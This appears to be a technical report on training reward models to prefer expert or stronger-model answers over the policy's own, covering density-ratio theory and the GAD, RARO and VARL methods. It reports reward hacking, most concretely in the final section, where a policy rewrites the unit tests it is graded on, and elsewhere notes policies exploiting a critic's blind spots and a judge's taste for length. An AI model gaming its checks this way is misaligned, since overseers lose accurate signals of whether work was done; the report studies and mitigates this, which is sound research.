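# Training Reward Models to Prefer a Stronger Reference over the Policy's Own Outputs

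## What does it mean to use a stronger model or an expert as the reference?

Training a reward model to prefer a stronger reference improves a language model without grading its answers. A developer collects answers from a source that should be better than the model, either human experts or a more capable model, and pairs them with the model's own answers to the same prompts. The reward model, a separate model that scores answers, learns to give the collected answers high scores and the model's own answers low ones. The developer then trains the original model to raise its score, which pulls its answers towards those of the better source. Nobody compares the two answers to decide which is better, which makes the technique cheap but also causes most of its problems.

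### Policy, reward and preference

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt x and the tokens so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer y gives the probability of the whole answer, π(y | x). The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards.

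For some tasks, a program called a *verifier* can score the answer, for example by running code against unit tests or checking the final figure in a calculation. Most requests to a language model have no verifier, so developers usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence. The policy first goes through *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), where it learns to reproduce given answers token by token. Human labellers then read pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A *reward model* learns from these pairs to give any prompt and answer a single score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that its answers score well. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the policy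 directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

A reward model only approximates human judgement, so the policy can learn to produce answers that score well without doing the task better. This is called *reward hacking*. To limit it, developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the *initial policy*, the policy before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

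The word "reference" often has a different meaning in the literature. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025), like many other papers, calls the fixed model in the KL penalty a "reference policy". *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses the same term in a method that also trains on expert answers. In that method, the KL penalty holds the policy close to its weaker starting point, while the expert answers pull it away. In this report, *reference* means only the stronger model or the human experts.

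### Source labels and quality labels

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) distinguishes experts who judge what a learner does from experts who show it what to do. RLHF trains a reward model on judgments, whereas this technique uses examples of the expert's work. The reward model learns to score the reference's answers (*positives*) high and the current policy's answers (*negatives*) low. A reward model trained to tell the two apart is called a *discriminator*. Some developers train it once and freeze it, while others keep it online by retraining it on the policy's latest answers as the policy changes.

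The resulting data have the same format as preference data: a prompt, two answers, and a mark on one of them. In preference data, the mark is a *quality label*, because a person, a judge or a verifier examined the answers and found one of them better. When a reference answer is paired with a policy answer, the mark is a *source label*, which records where each answer came from. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) refers to "source-based expert-vs-policy labels" and avoids using them, because if all expert text goes on one side and all policy text on the other, the reward model has an incentive to separate the two by style, whatever the quality of the reasoning.

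A source label takes no extra work to obtain and is always correct about where an answer came from, since the developer already knows this. How well it indicates quality depends on the *gap*, the difference in quality between reference answers and policy answers. When the gap is large, the reference answer is better nearly every time, so the source label is a decent substitute for the missing quality judgement. But the label stays the same when the policy writes an answer as good as the reference's, or better. That answer is then a *false negative*, and the reward model learns to give good answers low scores.

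### Why developers leave out the comparison

The argument from supply is simple enough. Cai and colleagues point to analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis, where the criteria are hard to specify and acceptable answers vary widely, so that nobody can write a verifier. Preference labels would work but take time and money to collect. Sun and van der Schaar add that they are often noisy or ambiguous, and that showing data to annotators can raise privacy problems. Expert answers, meanwhile, already exist in bulk for many of these subjects, and Cai and colleagues give highly upvoted answers on the question site Stack Exchange as an example. (An upvote does carry a judgement of quality, but readers were ranking that answer against other people's answers, and never against the policy's.)

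Sun and van der Schaar themselves raise a reasonable objection to collecting demonstrations. Asking the users of a chat product to write ideal answers would be prohibitively expensive, and people are generally better at choosing between two answers than at writing one. But the expense depends mostly on where the answers come from. A demonstration is expensive when somebody has to write it, and cheap when it already exists in an archive or a stronger model can produce it on request. The economic case for demonstrations is therefore much weaker for experts whom a developer must hire than for archives or stronger models.

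Expert answers can be used directly for SFT, which needs no reinforcement learning and is the normal choice. One argument for training a reward model on them instead is that errors can accumulate after SFT. During SFT the policy predicts each token of an expert's text from the expert's own preceding tokens, but in use it has to continue text that it wrote itself. A mistake can lead it into a situation the training data did not cover, where further mistakes are more likely. Sun and van der Schaar cite a classic worst-case result that, with an error rate of ε per step, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε, compared with Tε for a learner that practises on situations it creates itself while the expert supplies the right action in each. For an answer of 1,000 tokens and an error rate of one in a thousand, Tε is one mistake, while T²ε is 1,000, or every token in the answer.

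That comparison makes the alternative look somewhat better than it is. A discriminator usefully scores the policy's own text, but it does not supply the correct next token as the expert in the theorem does. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind compared SFT with several relatives of the technique. When they added the model's own outputs to a fixed set of demonstrations, the answers became more varied, but accuracy on school mathematics improved only minimally. Their explanation is that a language model cannot take back a token, so it has limited ways to recover from a mistake even if training covers the situation.

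The more important difference is that SFT produces only a better policy, while reward modelling produces a model that can grade answers that were not in the data. Developers can use that model for further training, to filter out bad answers in deployment, or to pick the best of several candidates. The fine-tuned model's own probabilities were a poor substitute when Wulfmeier and colleagues tested them as a score. On a summarisation task, their rank correlation with ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, was −0.05. A reward extracted from the demonstrations and a small share of the model's own outputs reached 0.64. On translation the figures were −0.05 and 0.43, and on school mathematics −0.02 and 0.17.

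These numbers show that demonstrations contain a usable signal that SFT does not expose, but they are weaker evidence that the signal reflects quality. ROUGE and the equivalent metric for translation measure resemblance to a human text, which is close to what the reward model was learning to detect. The correlation was weakest on mathematics, where the metric was whether the final answer was correct. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to the metric, which ignores the rest of the solution, and they may be right.

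### Where the idea comes from

The technique is much older than its use on language models. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that optimises it. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function that a given behaviour optimises, assuming the behaviour is optimal.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) turned this into a training method. Its motivating example is motorway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane position and the safety of pedestrians. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not think they could write down the weights for these factors. Their algorithm summarises each policy by how often certain features occur, such as collisions or driving in the middle lane. It labels the expert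 +1 and every policy found so far −1, then looks for the weighting of features that separates them by the widest margin. It trains a new policy with that weighting as the reward, adds that policy to the negatives, and repeats the process until the margin is small.

Abbeel and Ng's method has all the essentials of the modern technique, along with a guarantee that the modern technique has lost. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. A policy that matches the expert on every feature must then match the expert on any weighted sum of them, including the true reward, so the method reaches roughly expert performance even if it never discovers the true reward. The assumption is tolerable for driving in a simulator, but nobody has such a list of features for a good essay.

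In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano observed that the "reward function" in this scheme is really a classifier that recognises the expert, and gave an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a human player of a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learning program can't do. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. The program then keeps trying to collect stars and scores very few points, although it could have scored as high as the human. This can happen even when every label is correct, because collecting a star shows who is playing, not how well they play.

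Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced *generative adversarial networks* in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. They trained one network to produce images and another, the discriminator, to estimate the probability that an image came from the training data rather than the generator. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with competition improving both until the forgeries pass for genuine. The discriminator's training labels record only where each image came from, not how good it is.

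*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) trains a discriminator to separate an expert's actions from the policy's, and uses its output as the policy's training signal. Ho and Ermon compared this method with behavioural cloning, as SFT is called in robotics, on nine simulated control tasks. For a walking humanoid, cloning never got past 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method equalled the expert at every dataset size they tried. Cloning needed less data on one of the nine, a reaching task. The experts were themselves neural networks, which Ho and Ermon had trained on each task's true cost function. The reference was therefore already a stronger model, and the result could be checked against the true cost function, which most language tasks don't have.

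Researchers have tried to apply adversarial training to text since at least 2017, but the move to large language models began around 2024 and was difficult. Wulfmeier and colleagues tried the adversarial method on two model families. On the smaller one, training was stable only when they started from a model that had already been through SFT, and they had great difficulty stabilising it on the other. By the end of 2025, both Cai and colleagues and Fanconi and colleagues were using methods derived from it to train models that reason step by step.

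### An example

Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student asking how to respond to a professor's email about a late assignment. The expert answer recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reasonable explanation, and includes a short draft with an apology and a blank for the new deadline. The inferior answer tells the student to say they were busy, since professors have to deal with it. Their tutorial uses the pair as preference data, with a quality label marking the expert answer as better. If the policy had written the inferior answer, a source label would also have favored the expert answer, so using it would have done no harm in this case.

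Suppose the policy instead writes, "Apologise in one line, name the day you will hand it in, and ask whether a late penalty applies." That is sound advice, and some students would prefer it, yet it still goes into the training data as a negative. The developer knows the prompt, the two texts and which one came from the reference, but not which is better, because nobody has compared them. The texts also differ in length, in warmth, and in whether they include a ready-made draft or suggest asking about the penalty. The reward model could use any of these differences to tell the sources apart, and the labels would be the same whichever of them matters to the student.

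## What does the reward model learn to compute?

A reward model trained on only a few answers can use any difference between the reference's answers and the policy's to tell them apart. With unlimited data, it would no longer have this choice, because the usual training losses have essentially one best solution, which depends only on how often the reference and the policy each give a particular answer.

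For a given prompt, the reference gives answer y with probability p(y), and the policy gives it with probability q(y). The *density ratio* p(y)/q(y) is 3 for an answer that the reference gives three times as often as the policy, and 1 for an answer that both give equally often. Its logarithm is positive when the reference gives the answer more often and negative when the policy does.

### Two losses with the same solution

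The simplest discriminator outputs a number D(y) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the reference wrote y. Training minimises the *binary cross-entropy*, which charges −log D(y) for every positive and −log(1 − D(y)) for every negative. Giving a reference answer 0.5 costs 0.69, and giving it 0.01 costs 4.61. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the contribution of a single answer to the average loss is proportional to

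−p(y) log D(y) − q(y) log(1 − D(y)).

The slope of this expression with respect to D(y) is −p/D + q/(1 − D). The slope is zero, and the loss lowest, at

D*(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for images, and *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. Bayes' rule gives the same number when p and q are known and each source is equally likely to have written the text. Rearranging shows that the discriminator's log odds equal the log density ratio, log(D*/(1 − D*)) = log(p/q).

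The alternative is the *Bradley-Terry loss*, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents as the standard way to train a reward model on preferences. The model gives each answer y a score r(y), which can be any real number, and the loss on a pair is −log σ(r(positive) − r(negative)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference in scores into a probability. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong et al., 2025) uses this loss with answers from GPT-5-Chat as positives and the policy's own answers as negatives.

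To find its optimum, take two possible answers to the same prompt, i and j. A pair with i as the positive and j as the negative turns up with probability p_i q_j, and a pair with the roles reversed with probability p_j q_i. The loss is lowest when σ(r_i − r_j) matches the share of these pairs in which i is the positive, which requires

r_i − r_j = log(p_i/q_i) − log(p_j/q_j).

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the only scoring rule that satisfies this for every pair is r(y) = log(p(y)/q(y)) + c, where c is the same for all answers to a prompt.

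The constant c can differ from prompt to prompt, and the data do not determine it. *Poolwise* (2026) points out that adding any number to all the scores for one prompt leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. If an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, we therefore can't tell from the scores which is more typical of the reference. This isn't a problem in GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt with their group average, because subtracting the average removes c. The unknown constant would matter if a developer wanted to discard every answer below a fixed score.

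Cross-entropy does fix the constant if there are as many positives as negatives. Otherwise, as *DMAD* (2026) notes for image generators, the log odds also include the log of the ratio of positives to negatives. With eight policy answers for every reference answer, all the log odds would shift by −2.08. Damani and colleagues sample answers in groups of eight but keep the classes balanced by drawing one negative from each group.

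In theory, the Bradley-Terry and cross-entropy losses have the same optimum, but Ye and colleagues got different results when they trained a 3-billion-parameter policy using each. With GPT-4o as the judge, Bradley-Terry scored 48.9 on their main chat test, cross-entropy 47.9, and SFT 47.5. The difference between the two losses must therefore come from how training approaches the optimum or how the score becomes a reward.

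### Typical of the reference, or good?

Suppose answers to a math question come in three types. The reference mostly gives correct and concise answers, while the policy's answers are mostly wrong.

| Answer type | Reference (p) | Policy (q) | Log ratio | D | log D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and concise | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Correct and padded | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
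| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.6 | −1.79 | 0.14 | −1.95 |

These scores rank correct answers above wrong ones and concise answers above padded ones, although nobody graded any answers. The ranking is right because, in this example, the reference's habits are also traits of good answers.

Suppose there is a fourth type, a correct answer by an unusual method. The reference gives it 1% of the time, taken from its share of concise answers, and the policy gives it 10% of the time, taken from its share of wrong ones. Its log ratio is log(0.01/0.10) = −2.30. Wrong answers now make up 10% of the reference's answers and 50% of the policy's, so they score log(0.10/0.50) = −1.61. The score depends only on these frequencies, not on correctness, so the unusual correct answer gets the lowest score of all and training makes it rarer.

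The same answer's score can also change sign when the policy changes. If the policy gave the unusual answer only 0.1% of the time, that answer would score +2.30, the highest in the group. If the policy were wrong only 5% of the time, its wrong answers would get a positive score, log(0.10/0.05) = 0.69, because the reference makes that mistake more often. So the score measures how much more likely the reference is than the policy to give an answer, and it reflects quality only to the extent that quality correlates with this. *TAD* (2026), which applies a log-ratio reward to robot control, also distinguishes resembling the teacher from succeeding at the task.

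q is the distribution the negatives came from, which may not be the current policy. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the reference gives two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the policy gives them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If all the negatives come from the current policy, the reward model's scores for the two answers differ by 2.77. If half come from earlier policies that gave the two answers equally often, the difference falls to 2.01, even though the reference and the current policy are unchanged.

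### Why following the reward moves the policy towards the reference

The KL divergence from the policy q to the reference p is the average of log(q/p) over the policy's own answers. If the reward is log(p/q), the policy's average reward is therefore −KL(q‖p), so raising it lowers the divergence. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows this equality for individual tokens.

There is a complication, because the reward itself contains q. Reinforcement learning treats the scores as fixed numbers during an update, though they would change as soon as the policy did. Fortunately, this makes no difference for a small step. If the probabilities change by small amounts δ(y), the divergence changes by

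Σ δ(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) + Σ δ(y).

The second sum comes from the change in the reward, and it is zero because probabilities add up to one. The remaining sum is exactly the update with fixed scores. *Transfer-Stratified On-Policy Distillation for RL-Improved Reasoning Teachers* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to train a small model on a larger one whose token probabilities are available. When those probabilities are unavailable, as with human experts and most commercial models, a discriminator can estimate the ratio from text alone.

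In the three-answer example, the divergence starts at 0.77. Suppose an update multiplies each probability by e^(reward/2) and rescales them to sum to one. The policy moves from 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 to about 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29, and the divergence falls to 0.15. Refitting the reward model gives log ratios of 0.37, 0.02 and −1.07. Padded answers have lost nearly all their reward because the policy now produces them about as often as the reference does.

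Without refitting, the reward model would keep its old scores of 1.10, 0.41 and −1.79. A second update would bring the policy exactly to the reference, but two more would move it past the reference, to probabilities of about 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. Eventually every answer would be concise, and the divergence would be back up to 0.51. The guarantee therefore covers one small step at a time, with a newly fitted reward model for each. A KL penalty towards the initial policy also changes where the policy ends up, which is then somewhere between the reference and its starting point. Ma and colleagues give the penalty a weight of only 0.001, so their policy would end up very close to the reference.

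The direction of the divergence also matters. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) points out that SFT minimises KL(p‖q), which averages over the reference's answers and so penalises the policy for failing to cover any of them. KL(q‖p) averages over the policy's answers, so the policy can ignore much of what the reference does with little penalty. Suppose the reference gives some excellent answer 30% of the time and the policy gives it 0.1% of the time. Its log ratio is 5.7, a large reward, but the chance that it appears among eight sampled answers is below 1%. Chen and colleagues show the same effect in the gradient, which for each token is proportional to the probability that the policy already gives it. The reward is much better at making the policy choose well among things it sometimes does than at teaching it something new.

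### Turning the score into a reward

A developer with a trained discriminator can use the log ratio, D, or log D as the policy's reward. For a perfect discriminator, all three rank answers identically, so picking the best of several candidates gives the same result with each. The choice does affect training, because the update depends on the size of each reward.

Damani and colleagues needed to choose a transformation because their method, VARL, multiplies the discriminator's reward by a verifier's verdict of 1 or 0. They considered four, including D and the log ratio, and wanted one that is non-negative and bounded. The log ratio is neither. In the four-answer example, it would give the unusual correct answer 1 × −2.30 and a wrong answer 0, so the policy would be rewarded more for being wrong. Log D has the same problem because it is negative for every answer. D gives the unusual correct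 answer 0.09, which is small but still more than a wrong answer gets, and it was the only one of the four to meet both conditions. Negative rewards are not a problem for methods without a verifier, because GRPO subtracts the group average anyway.

However, limiting the reward can hide differences between answers. D is about 0.01 for an answer that the policy gives 100 times as often as the reference, and about 0.001 for one it gives 1,000 times as often. These rewards are almost the same, although the log ratios differ by 2.3. A weak policy whose answers all look unlike the reference's would therefore learn little from D about which of them are least bad. Using log D keeps those answers well separated and compresses only the differences among answers that the discriminator already scores close to 1. *TAD* keeps the log ratio but trains the discriminator towards targets of 0.9 and 0.1 instead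 of 1 and 0, which limits the reward at the optimum to between −2.20 and 2.20.

The choice of reward also determines which measure of difference the policy reduces. Damani and colleagues associate the log ratio with KL(q‖p) and D with the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, a bounded measure based on (p − q)²/(p + q). Their calculation is correct for the average reward under a perfect discriminator, but an actual update holds D fixed, which changes the result when the reward is D. Let m be the equal mixture of p and q. The derivative of KL(p‖m) with respect to q(y) is −p/(p + q), which is −D(y), so using D as the reward lowers KL(p‖m). For log D, Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* that the update lowers KL(m‖p), which they call a softened reverse KL. All these divergences reach zero only when policy and reference agree, so in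 the ideal case the choice affects how the policy changes during training but not the final policy.

Wiliński and colleagues use log D, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced to strengthen the training signal for image generators. The original argument for log D relied on passing gradients through the generated image, which is impossible with sampled text. Wiliński and colleagues concede that this argument gives no reason to expect more stable training in their case.

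### The same update from maximum likelihood

Cai and colleagues arrive at nearly the same procedure without starting from a discriminator. They share SFT's goal of making the expert's answers as probable as possible. For a policy that reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer is a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many chains to compute that sum. So they instead adjust a reward, looking for one that would produce a policy that makes the expert's answers probable.

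Let π₀ be the initial policy and β the weight of the KL penalty. The policy that best trades off reward against penalty is

π(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Raising the reward of an expert answer raises its probability, but it also raises Z, which lowers the probability of everything else. Working out both effects gives the direction in which to adjust the reward model:

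(1/β) × (average gradient of r on expert answers − average gradient of r on policy answers).

Training raises the reward on what the expert writes and lowers it on what the policy writes. Suppose each of the three answer types has its own score, starting at zero, and the policy is still the initial one. The first training step then changes the scores in proportion to p − q, which is +0.4, +0.1 and −0.5. A discriminator that starts at D = 0.5 everywhere takes its first step in the same direction.

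The adjustments stop when the policy gives each answer as often as the expert does. Solving for the reward at that point gives r(y) = β log(p(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant. This is the density ratio again, but with the initial policy in the denominator, so the reward still distinguishes between answers as the policy approaches the expert. A discriminator refitted on the latest answers instead ends up outputting 0.5 for every answer.

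In the basic form of their method, Cai and colleagues define the reward as the probability that a critic, itself a language model, labels an answer "expert", and they train the critic by rewarding correct labels instead of using a logarithmic loss. To be right as often as possible, the critic should always label an answer "expert" when p is greater than q and never when p is smaller. An optimal critic would therefore give concise and padded answers the same reward of 1, and wrong ones 0. The reward would still favour answers that the policy gives too rarely, but it would no longer measure how rarely, because the density ratio comes from the logarithm, which heavily penalizes overconfidence. In the final version, the critic compares two answers and can declare a tie, so the formula for single answers applies only loosely.

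### What the derivation assumes

All these results describe a reward model that has minimised its average loss over unlimited data. Real datasets often contain only one reference answer per prompt, and two long answers are almost never identical, so nobody can count how often each source gives a particular long answer. The reward model has to group similar answers and estimate a ratio for each group, and the mathematics does not determine which answers count as similar.

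The proofs also assume the model can give any score to any answer. Trained on a finite dataset, such a model could memorise the label of every text and learn nothing about new ones. Restricting the model helps with this but changes what it computes. Wiliński and colleagues' discriminator sees only eight features of an answer: ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, five topic proportions and the length. They show that once the two sources match in the averages of these features, their squares and their pairwise products, the optimal discriminator of this kind outputs 0.5 for everything. A difference in factual accuracy that did not change those averages would earn no reward. Shannon and colleagues note that even with a suitable model, the discriminator in practice always falls somewhat short of its optimum, so the updates follow the divergence only approximately.

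Finally, Ma and colleagues' theorem requires both sources to give every answer a nonzero probability. An answer that neither source ever gives doesn't affect the loss, so the reward model could give it any score. If the policy later produces such an answer and its score happens to be high, reinforcement learning will make the answer more common. A frozen reward model can't correct this error, but an online one can once the new answers enter its training data as negatives.

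## How do the main methods work, and what have they achieved?

Five recent methods apply this theory in training. They differ mainly in what the reward model receives: a single answer, a pair of answers, only the answers that passed a verifier, a few ratings of an answer, or an answer with a reference answer to the same prompt.

### GAD: scoring one answer at a time

Ye and colleagues at Microsoft call their method Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. They sent 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations to GPT-5-Chat and kept one answer to each. The policies were open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The discriminator starts as a copy of the policy, with an extra layer that outputs one number after the last token of an answer.

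Training begins with a warm-up of one pass through the data. The policy goes through SFT on the GPT-5-Chat answers, while the discriminator learns to score those answers above the policy's own. For two more passes, each prompt goes through four steps:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. The discriminator scores each of them.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with a positive result more likely.
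4. The discriminator trains on eight pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each pair combines the GPT-5-Chat answer with one of the policy's eight.

Dividing by the standard deviation of a group's scores discards the size of the log density ratios and keeps only how the answers in the group compare. An answer that scores 3 in a group with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a result of +1, and it would still get +1 if all the scores were a hundred times closer together. Cai and colleagues and Damani and colleagues both left this division out of their versions of GRPO, and Cai and colleagues say that it introduced bias in their setting.

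In the main evaluation of GAD, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each test prompt, then rated that answer and the policy's out of ten. The published scores are presumably the policy's share of the combined ratings, since they are all close to 50. On 500 new prompts from the same collection, GAD raised the 14-billion-parameter policy's score from 50.0 to 52.1, while SFT on the same data raised it only to 50.6. GPT-5-Chat itself scored 51.7. The 3-billion-parameter policy scored 45.8 before training, 47.5 after SFT and 48.9 after GAD, about the same as a model more than twice its size after SFT. GAD also did better than SFT on prompts from other collections. On one set, SFT lowered the largest policy's score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4.

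The claim that a 14-billion-parameter model caught up with GPT-5-Chat needs some caution. GPT-4o's scores barely separated the two models even before training. On Vicuna, a set of 80 questions, the policy scored 50.0 and GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9. On the main test, the trained policy's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 322 before training and 329 for GPT-5-Chat. After training, all five policies wrote longer answers than the reference on this test, and the judge's instructions listed level of detail as one of the things to rate. Ye and colleagues also used the GPT-4o score to choose which version of each policy to report, although they ruled out versions with unacceptable answer lengths.

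The extra length is also odd because a policy that had matched GPT-5-Chat's distribution would have matched its length. Training must therefore have stopped some way short of the optimum described in the previous section.

Human annotators compared three of the GAD-trained policies with the same models before training and after SFT. In almost every comparison, GAD won on more than half of the prompts and lost on fewer than 30%. This is good evidence that GAD improves a policy, and does so more than SFT. But the annotators did not compare GAD with GPT-5-Chat, so only GPT-4o's judgments support the claim that the two are on par.

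The choice of loss mattered more on unfamiliar prompts. On the test sets other than the main one, the 3-billion-parameter policy averaged 47.9 with the Bradley-Terry loss and 46.4 with cross-entropy. SFT scored 46.2, so the cross-entropy version lost nearly all its advantage over SFT. Increasing the discriminator from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters lowered this policy's main-test score from 48.9 to 47.8, and Ye and colleagues conclude that the two models need to be evenly matched.

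### RARO: comparing two answers

A discriminator like GAD's has to score a response without reasoning first. This is a serious limitation in mathematics, where recognising a correct answer can take as much effort as finding it. *Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization* (RARO), which Cai and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the discriminator with a critic that reasons before it decides.

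One language model acts as both policy and critic. As the policy, it receives a question, reasons step by step and gives an answer. As the critic, it receives the question, an expert answer and a policy answer, but not the policy's reasoning. It reasons about the two answers, then picks one or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer. Each gets a partial reward for a tie. The critic's reward still depends on a label saying which answer came from the expert, so it gets nothing for picking the policy's answer even when that answer is better.

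A single GRPO update trains both roles at once. Half of the critic's pairs contain new answers from the policy, and the other half contain answers from a store of all earlier ones. Without this store, the policy learned to cycle through old tricks that the critic no longer detected. On mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing the store cut accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as SFT. Removing the critic's reasoning cut it to 35.9%, because the critic then labelled every pair a tie.

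Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the policy must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a large collection of mathematics problems with known answers. In the poetry task, the experts were published poets, and the score was how often the judge preferred the policy's poem to the human one.

| Task and policy size | Before training | SFT | Iterative DPO | RARO | RL with a verifier |
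|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry win rate, 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

On Countdown, RARO achieved 94% of the improvement that a verifier produced. But the task is unusually favourable. GPT-5 supplied the expert solutions, and Cai and colleagues discarded every puzzle it could not solve, so the positive examples were always correct. Checking a proposed solution requires only arithmetic, so the critic could learn to act as a verifier. On DeepMath, where the critic may have to solve the problem itself, RARO achieved 60% of the verifier's improvement.

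RARO's accuracy on Countdown rose from 33.1%, which is worse than SFT, to 61.3% when the policy's reasoning budget increased from 256 tokens to 4,096. SFT trained the policy on final answers without any reasoning, so extra tokens made no difference to it. Much of RARO's advantage over SFT therefore comes from learning to search for a solution, trying combinations and backing up when they fail. Iterative DPO also trained on pairs that favoured the expert over the policy, but without a critic. It did slightly worse than SFT on Countdown and poetry and clearly worse on DeepMath, so the pairs alone evidently don't explain RARO's results.

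A test after training gives better evidence that the critic learned something about correctness. Cai and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each DeepMath problem from the 7-billion-parameter policy and ran a knockout tournament among them, with the critic judging each match. Accuracy rose from 57.8% with one answer to 68.4% with 16. On Countdown, the tournament raised accuracy from 54.4% to 75.0%. All the candidates came from the policy, so the critic could not have chosen well just by recognising the expert's style.

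The poetry results are harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation's website and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged the poems. The policy's win rate of 25% is a large improvement on 1.2%, but the judge still preferred the human poem three times out of four. A tournament among the policy's poems left the win rate at 25%, so there is little sign that the critic could pick out the poems the judge would prefer. The rewards also oscillated during training, unlike on the two mathematical tasks.

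RARO is somewhat slower than training with a verifier. Each step took 15% longer on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps on Countdown, because the critic has to be trained before it can help improve the policy.

### VARL: adding a discriminator to a verifier

Verifiers also miss some aspects of quality. Unit tests can show that a program works, but not that it is easy to maintain. *Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (VARL), by Damani and colleagues, uses a verifier for correctness and demonstrations for everything else. Its reward is the verifier's result multiplied by the discriminator's output D (see the previous section).

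Wrong answers earn nothing whatever their D, so the discriminator trains only on policy answers that pass the verifier. It therefore has to tell the sources apart by something other than the policy's mistakes. The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps. After that, to keep it from getting too far ahead of the policy, Damani and colleagues update it only when its accuracy on the latest answers falls below 80%. Half of its negatives are recent, and half are sampled at random from all the policy's answers that have passed the verifier.

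The first experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs from programming competitions, each with a human-written fix. VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%. A policy trained on the unit tests alone was about as accurate, but it tended to rewrite the whole program, despite instructions not to. VARL's changes were about as small as the human ones. A policy trained on the discriminator alone also made small changes, but its accuracy did not improve.

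That last result suggests a limit on what this kind of discriminator can teach. It seems to have learned to judge only the size of a change, which is easy to see in the demonstrations, and not whether the change is correct, which has to be worked out. RARO's critic did better on mathematics, possibly because it can reason before it decides, but this is only a guess because the tasks and models were different.

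The second test was story writing, with 25,000 highly rated human stories from the discussion site Reddit as demonstrations. No program can verify a story, so another language model compared each one with a human story, which means the reward already included a judgement of quality. GPT-5.5, a separate judge, preferred VARL's stories to the human ones 22% of the time, up from 2% before training. Training on the first model's verdict alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but the stories became much alike. More than half of these had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories, and 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. The discriminator kept the stories varied and closer to human writing.

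### VARL with a flawed verifier

The third test examined reward hacking. In Countdown-Code, the policy receives a number puzzle, an empty solution file and a file of tests. It has to fill in the solution and return both files, leaving the tests unchanged. The training reward comes from running the returned solution against the *returned* tests, so a policy can earn the full reward by rewriting the tests. Damani and colleagues measured hacking as this reward minus the score on the original tests. OpenAI's o4-mini generated the demonstrations, 10% of which also hacked the tests.

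A 3-billion-parameter policy trained on the flawed reward alone soon began editing the tests instead of solving the puzzles. Damani and colleagues tried a KL penalty towards the initial policy with weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, but the hacking rate stayed above 96% with all three. With VARL, it was about 1%. VARL also raised the share of puzzles that the policy actually solved from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as with training on the original tests.

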